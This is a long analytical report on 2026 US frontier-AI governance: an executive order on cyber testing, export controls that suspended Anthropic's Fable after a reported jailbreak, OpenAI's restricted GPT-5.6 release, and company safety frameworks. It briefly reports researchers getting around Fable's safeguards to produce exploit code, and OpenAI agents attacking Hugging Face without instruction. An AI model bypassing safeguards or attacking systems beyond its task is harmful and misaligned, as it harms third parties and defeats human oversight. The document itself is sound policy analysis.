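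The order's window for government access is at most 30 days and comes before the release to trusted partners, not before the public release. A developer that planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October could give officials access from 1 September, or for only three days. The order doesn't set when the developer may release the model to everyone else. An earlier plan had a 90-day window. The president scrapped it after industry leaders argued that it would slow American developers relative to China, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

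The order has no provision for a test that goes badly. If officials find that a model can break into hospital networks, the order gives them no power to delay it or to require a safeguard.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. As Just Security, a website on national security law, pointed out, the president could not lawfully have created one in this order anyway, because he invoked no statute that would support it. The clause applies only to section 3, so it does not ban mandatory licensing outright, although R Street wrote that the order "explicitly bars" it. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the order.

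Some parts of the order do have force. It tells the Department of Homeland Security to issue binding directives on the cyber defence of civilian federal agencies, and the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. These measures could limit the damage from an attack, but they put no duty on the companies that build AI models.

### What a cyber benchmark misses

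The order's test measures only cyber capabilities, so it leaves out biological weapons, loss of control and slow social change. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety (whether systems act in line with human values) towards AI security (protection against threats such as cyberattacks). President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, put more weight on safety.

A cyber benchmark might still flag some models that pose a loss-of-control risk. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were capable hackers. But such a benchmark measures how well a model can hack when testers ask it to. A high score would not have predicted that OpenAI's agents would attack a company nobody had told them to attack.

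Long-term risks would be difficult to cover even with a wider benchmark, because thirty days of testing can't show how a society will change after ten years of relying on a model. The scheme is also voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to identify the risks.

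### Anthropic's two and a half weeks without Fable

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. In February, the president had ordered agencies to stop using its models after the company refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was challenging that label in court.

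On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report.

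On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The requirement did not cover citizens and lawful permanent residents, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a technique for bypassing safeguards.

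Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but not for Fable. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

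The Commerce Department justified dropping the licence requirement partly by Anthropic's promises to detect and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos. The department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models and their safeguards, and computing power for its research.

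No statute required any of these promises, so they are voluntary. But Anthropic made them while its strongest public model was off the market, and breaking them could lead to another letter. They are therefore harder to abandon than an ordinary safety policy, which a company can amend when it likes.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

The National Cyber Director's office and the White House's science policy office asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit the rollout of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies instead of the general public.

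Accounts differ on how much control the government had. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government had approved it. According to Quartz (2026), chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer.

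Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders of computer systems. The administration gave the go-ahead for a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

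The framework in the executive order did not exist yet, so no published rule governed the request. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen its main rival lose two products in one evening.

### The two laws Commerce cited

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation needs. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the letters usually concern specific buyers and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

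Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions on which the letter rested. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries or serve their purposes.

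Those countries include Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered every foreign person, so a Canadian accountant lost access on the same ground as a Russian intelligence officer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found this odd and noted that Commerce had not explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing that foreign intelligence services would use them, but it knew of no precedent for imposing a worldwide requirement in response.

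The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available to the public, and Harvard Law Review described this as a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the controls. The argument seems weak for these two models, because people could use Fable but not download it, and only a few partners had access to Mythos. It would be much stronger for an open-weight model, so export controls may be least useful against models that a developer can't recall.

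### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Fable and Mythos run on servers that Anthropic controls or rents, so a user in Paris can send a question and get an answer without the weights leaving those servers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein separated three things that Commerce might be trying to control.

| What Commerce controls | Fit with export law | Who loses access |
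|---|---|---|
| The weights | Good, because they are the technology itself | Foreign employees who handle them |
| Dangerous answers | Arguable, if an answer is information needed to make or use a controlled item | Foreign users who would receive such answers |
| Any use of the running model | Doubtful | All foreign users |

The letter took the broadest approach, and Commerce's own past guidance counts against it. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. In January, the House of Representatives had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

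Commerce could answer that using a model reveals more than using ordinary software does, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers (distillation). Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review replied with a comparison to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should be treated differently.

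Rozenshtein still considered the legal framework "facially plausible", and no court has tested it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. Any company that receives such a letter will face the same uncertainty, and may also find it quicker to negotiate than to sue.

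Even if courts accepted the theory, export control would be a crude tool against catastrophic risk. It does not stop an American from using a model to attack a power grid or from passing the model's answers to someone abroad, and it does not address a model that escapes its developer's control inside an American data centre. The June letter led to a complete shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept selling to everyone the letter didn't cover.

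### The government's case for the letter

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the letter as a last resort. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. In Sacks's view, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July, as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said they did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an is-informed letter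 does not need their formal agreement.

Anthropic, however, reported that in its tests several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable had. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. The government has published no comparable evidence.

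Officials could still have reasonably worried that a technique that bypasses Fable's safeguards for a minor task might lead someone to a method for serious ones, since Fable has the same abilities as Mythos behind those safeguards. They also had to act before they could be sure. This would justify a short suspension while experts checked the report. It does not explain why the government gave Anthropic no written reasons, or why it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

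Members of both parties were uneasy at the hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

### The unpublished framework

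A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the administration had finalised the voluntary framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies and told them the White House would not publish it, as Forlini reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

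Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that "state-of-the-art" is not clearly defined. "National security risks" could cover more than the cyber test in the executive order, perhaps including biological weapons. But the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, thought the leaked details left out many core safety concerns.

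The framework excluded open models at first, but a day later The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering adding them. Excluding them is strange if the aim is to prevent catastrophe, because a review before release matters most when the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear who could be a trusted partner, and whether a foreign government could be one. This could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped test Fable before its release.

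Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. His distinction seems right, because developers could game a published benchmark but would gain little unfair advantage from knowing who decides, how long a review takes or how a company can object.

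Secrecy also undermines a voluntary scheme. Industry sources told Semafor that companies left out of the briefings may not join because they know too little about it. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argued that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules. Stan also reported that a coalition from left and right wanted the rules published.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and then sued, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds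 All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The nonprofit had also asked which law authorizes the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

### Licensing, scaffold or overreach

Critics from across the political spectrum think the United States now licenses frontier models in practice. Dean Ball made this case on 26 June in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that secret testing rules violate the rule of law.

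Kessler's testimony supports them. Representative Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the path in the executive order. A company that declines might therefore lose its foreign customers, so its choice is not free.

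This arrangement is less of a system than the word "licensing" suggests. A licensing authority normally publishes its criteria, gives reasons for its decisions and lets applicants appeal. Here, a developer can't look up the standard it has to meet, and a company that never approaches the government may hear nothing from it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, worries that officials could show favouritism, for example by secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic one. But it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and review by the courts.

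Others see value in the order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, described it as the scaffolding for a workable mandatory system because it creates a government benchmark that could show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Anthropic also wants a binding system. While objecting to the letter, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute.

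R Street opposes the power itself, arguing that once a president has used export controls in this way, any successor can use them against a company that has become inconvenient, and foreign customers will look for suppliers that Washington can't cut off. Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), added that a frontier model earns its best margins in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. The James Madison Institute thinks voluntary testing already gives the government what it needs.

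Fable is a difficult case for that last claim. According to Anthropic, the US government and other testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before its release. The Commerce Department still restricted it three days after launch, so voluntary testing did not reassure the government or protect the company. A law could settle in advance what evidence justifies a suspension, how long it lasts and who can overturn it. The law would also need a test that covers more than hacking.

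## Reading a company's safety policy

A company writes its safety framework alone and can change it, although the document can look like a contract, with definitions, thresholds and a list of duties. A careful reader therefore looks for where the company kept discretion, usually in what triggers a duty, who decides whether the trigger has occurred, and what exceptions apply.

Small differences in wording can change what a policy commits a company to. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards as its public reports describe them, or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Because of the word "or", Anthropic can weaken a safeguard and still keep this promise if it reports the change. Another sentence commits the company only to "a strong attempt" to stop lasting changes from significantly increasing risk.

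### If-then commitments

Most frameworks are built from if-then commitments. If a model reaches capability X, the company will delay it until safeguard Y is in place. For example, if a model can help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, the company must have filters that block such requests and security that prevents theft of the model's weights.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, argued that people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. A sceptic who expects no model to become dangerous gives up little by agreeing, and a worried person gets a plan in advance. The company's staff also get a target to work towards, and legislators can later require practices that companies have already tried. Karnofsky accepted that cautious companies might fall behind careless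 ones, so he favoured escape clauses for that case.

A promise in this form depends on the company's ability to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted that the possibility that the model had reached it was becoming harder to rule out, and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

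The "then" half of the promise can also be weaker than it looks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development", but only until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI writes itself.

This clause became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level. It released Astra two days later with stronger protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

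A reader who remembered only the words "halt further development" would have expected a longer stop. Still, the framework affected OpenAI's actions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but that statement did not commit it to doing so.

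### Three policies compared

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned AI |
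| Thresholds | One description of ability or use for each danger | High and Critical | "Critical capability levels" |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal group | Internal governance councils |
| Outside checks | Yearly review of procedure; review of risk reports in narrow cases or if its trust asks | When OpenAI thinks them warranted and feasible | Largely at the company's discretion |
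| Main way out | Strictest safeguards are only recommendations to the industry | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a risky system | May depend on whether other developers adopt similar safeguards |

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote their policies for larger disasters than California's SB 53 covers. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic has in mind dangers such as existential threats, and expressly declines to use SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. If a model acting without human oversight carried out a cyberattack that killed 200 people, the attack could meet SB 53's definition but be too small to meet either company's.

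OpenAI closely tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Slow harms will usually fail this test. A gradual loss of human influence, for example, is hard to measure, and people could in theory reverse it at many points.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework in April 2025, partly because it thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. A critic replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a wider response did not let OpenAI "off the hook". Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. In Europe, OpenAI still has to assess manipulation because it signed the EU Code of Practice, which names manipulation as a risk.

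Whether a threshold has been crossed can depend heavily on how the company defines it. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Suppose developers' computing power and the efficiency of their methods normally each triple every year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so the gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

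In July 2026 Anthropic added that it would not count toward the threshold cases where AI merely sustained progress that would otherwise have slowed, reasoning that steady progress is not a sign of runaway acceleration. This is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means a laboratory could depend on AI for much of its research and stay below the threshold, provided the AI could not replace all its researchers.

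Executives make the final decisions at both companies. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations, which top management can reject, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI's framework does not guarantee that the company will keep the staff who do the underlying work. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says that the team remains.

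Outside review is optional in most cases. Anthropic must get an external review of a risk report if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of independent trustees, asks for one. Otherwise it needs one only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out information important for judging the risk. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met. OpenAI promises independent tests of a model's abilities only if it thinks they are warranted, and only "when available and feasible".

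A precise threshold is easier to check than a vague one, but it can still be lenient. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said it would release a model only if the model lied in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with the test could check whether xAI had kept this promise, but a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it doesn't state how sure the company must be that they work. For this reason, a critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

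### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". Many readers took this to mean Anthropic would stop if it could not make a model safe enough, whatever its rivals did.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how a footnoted exception to Anthropic's promise to pause grew. The first version of the policy, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. From then on the promise to pause was conditional, though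 Anthropic did little to correct people who thought otherwise.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. It now lists what it will do regardless of other companies separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and writes of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Security strong enough to protect a model's weights from most state-backed thieves moved to the second list. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now also publishes a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments".

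Anthropic's main reason is that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models. The old policy also gave the company a motive to underestimate its models, because admitting that one had crossed a threshold could have forced a very expensive pause.

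In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that can automate research. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, has the risk under control. In the second case, Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

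Suppose that Anthropic builds such a model and one careless rival is three months behind. Anthropic does not have a safe lead, and not all its competitors are careful, so neither promise applies. Yet a commitment to wait would matter most in a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases, which leaves the decision open.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also pointed out that a real pause would have alarmed the public in a way that a worrying report will not. They became more positive because they thought the risk reports and the roadmap would make Anthropic more transparent, though the company still largely reports on itself. They had also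 thought a pause unlikely even before the change, and they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow.

The preference for honesty seems right, but it is also a reason to distrust any promise that would be very expensive to keep. Anthropic dropped its most demanding commitment before it had to give up a model to keep it. The argument about careless rivals will also get stronger as competition increases, so it could justify further cuts to the company's commitments.

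Smaller revisions also deserve attention. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard. Anthropic explained that few employees could carry out such a theft and that the dangers did not depend much on it. The explanation may be correct, but a company that revises a standard just before having to meet it invites suspicion. Anthropic does at least publish a list of changes with each version, so anyone can compare the old wording with the new.

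### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's equivalent exception is in a section on "marginal risk", the extra risk that one company's model adds to what already exists. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a system with High or Critical abilities and weaker safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

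Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of requests for help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks 50%. OpenAI could lower its standard to 60% and still be more protective than its rival. It would have to argue that the overall risk had barely changed, but that argument is easier to make when attackers can already use the rival's model.

The argument is sound if anyone can download an equally dangerous model with no safeguards, because strict filters on OpenAI's product will then frustrate honest biologists and stop few attackers. It is weaker if the rival runs its model on its own servers, because it could fix or withdraw the model the following week, or if the rival has few users, because many would-be attackers will use the product they already have.

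OpenAI can therefore weaken its safeguards in response to the least careful developer, but not to that developer's level. Anthropic's policy sets no such minimum, but it has a procedural check that OpenAI's clause lacks. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

### The Seoul commitments and the Paris Call

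Companies can reduce the problem of careless rivals by all making the same promise. Sixteen did so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Four more joined later. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

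Those words are stricter than anything in Anthropic's current policy, and they make no exception for a company whose rivals are careless. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can avoid a breach by deciding that a risk is tolerable. The signatories created no body to check compliance and agreed on no penalty. A signatory that never published a framework would have broken its word, but no one could have taken it to court for that alone.

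The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

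The shared alerts are new and could be useful, because laboratories may learn from one another's accidents. But the Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. It also contains no promise to withhold a dangerous model, which makes it weaker than the Seoul text on the most important point. Google and Meta did not sign, so the companies that did can still say that their rivals have promised less.

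### How a promise can become enforceable

State law provides the most direct route, since SB 53 makes a large developer follow the framework it publishes. But a company may have more than one document. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU Code. It described the older Preparedness Framework as including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework. If a promise appears only in the more ambitious document, the company can argue that SB 53 does not require it to keep that promise. Anyone checking a commitment therefore needs to know which document it is in.

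Consumer law can apply to both documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, and states have similar laws. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choices, but it does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The agency has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Such a case usually ends in an order, and a company that breaks the order can face a large fine. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

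A safety promise fits this pattern if it is specific. Investigators can check the claim "We test every frontier model for biological risk before release", but not "we take safety seriously". The law also doesn't stop a company from weakening its policy. If the company announces the change before acting on it, customers would have little basis to claim that it deceived them about what it did next. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company misled the public, may show how courts treat claims about AI safety.

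Investors can also sue under US securities law over a false statement of an important fact if the company made it knowingly or recklessly and the investors lost money by relying on it. This applies to private companies that sell shares as well as to listed ones. Courts usually dismiss suits over vaguely optimistic statements. The law protects investors rather than the public, so if a company skips its safety tests and its shares rise, shareholders have no loss to sue over.

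A contract can bind a developer more strictly than its own safety policy does. A bank or government department that buys access to a model could require the developer to maintain particular safeguards, and could attach the policy to the contract as it stood on the day of signing. The developer could not then escape the duty by amending its policy. But usually only the customer can enforce the contract, and it may accept a discount instead of pursuing a dispute.

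### Conditions on OpenAI and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. It could therefore restructure in October 2025 only if the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, did not object. Under the conditions they set, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the business. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' returns.

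The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also stop a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI can rewrite the Preparedness Framework at any time, but it cannot drop these conditions on its own, which makes them some of the firmest safety commitments any developer has made. Their weakness is that they leave a committee to decide what is safe instead of defining it, and almost all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect.

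Anthropic chose its structure without pressure from a regulator. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's business is now one too. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also needed the Trust's approval for its choice of outside reviewers.

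The Trust has less control over the policy itself. The board approves changes and must consult the trustees, but does not need their agreement. The board could therefore remove the rule that gives the Trust a say on arguments about marginal risk. The trustees could respond by choosing different directors, although a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

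Members of the public cannot enforce either company's purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its purpose against profit.

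## Checking whether companies keep their promises

Outsiders who can't enforce a company's safety promises can still try to check whether it keeps them. Researchers and watchdog groups have published several scorecards and a growing list of allegations. These are easy to misread because they cover different things: the quality of a company's written policy, whether the company discloses what it promised to disclose, and whether it acts as promised.

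Suppose a company promises that outside experts will test every new model for biological risk before release. Anyone can judge how precise the promise is and check whether the company published the test results. But finding out whether the experts had enough time and access requires asking them or seeing the company's records. A company could have a good policy without ever running the tests, or it could test every model and publish nothing.

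### Scoring the frameworks as documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and who is responsible for doing so. A framework could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that it did not mention the subject. Saying that the company "will" do something earned more than saying it "may consider" doing it.

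Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%. The median score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

These figures look bad partly because the standard comes from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Comparing the companies with one another is fairer. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a framework combining the best score any company had earned on each criterion would get 54%, three times the median. A company that calls stricter promises impractical therefore has to explain why a competitor has already made them. One possible explanation is that promises are easier to make when a company's models are far from dangerous. A company outside the five leading developers earned the best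 score on 16 of the 65 criteria.

SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Stelling and colleagues disclosed this and published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check for favouritism.

The method is good at detecting when companies weaken their promises. In its draft framework of February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research, but later removed the number.

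But a high score doesn't mean that a policy is strict, let alone that the company follows it. A clearly defined threshold scores well even if it is too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores are also out of date for at least Anthropic, because they cover its May 2025 policy, from before it dropped its promise to pause.

### Looking for public evidence of kept promises

Companies have had time to carry out the White House commitments of 2023, so researchers can now check whether they did. Sixteen companies signed, the last being Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' wording. Wang and colleagues searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence that each company had met each indicator.

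Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights from theft, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only 17% fits its other results. The remaining five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average could not have been above 21%.

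A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company has good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, so a company can disclose some information about its security without helping thieves.

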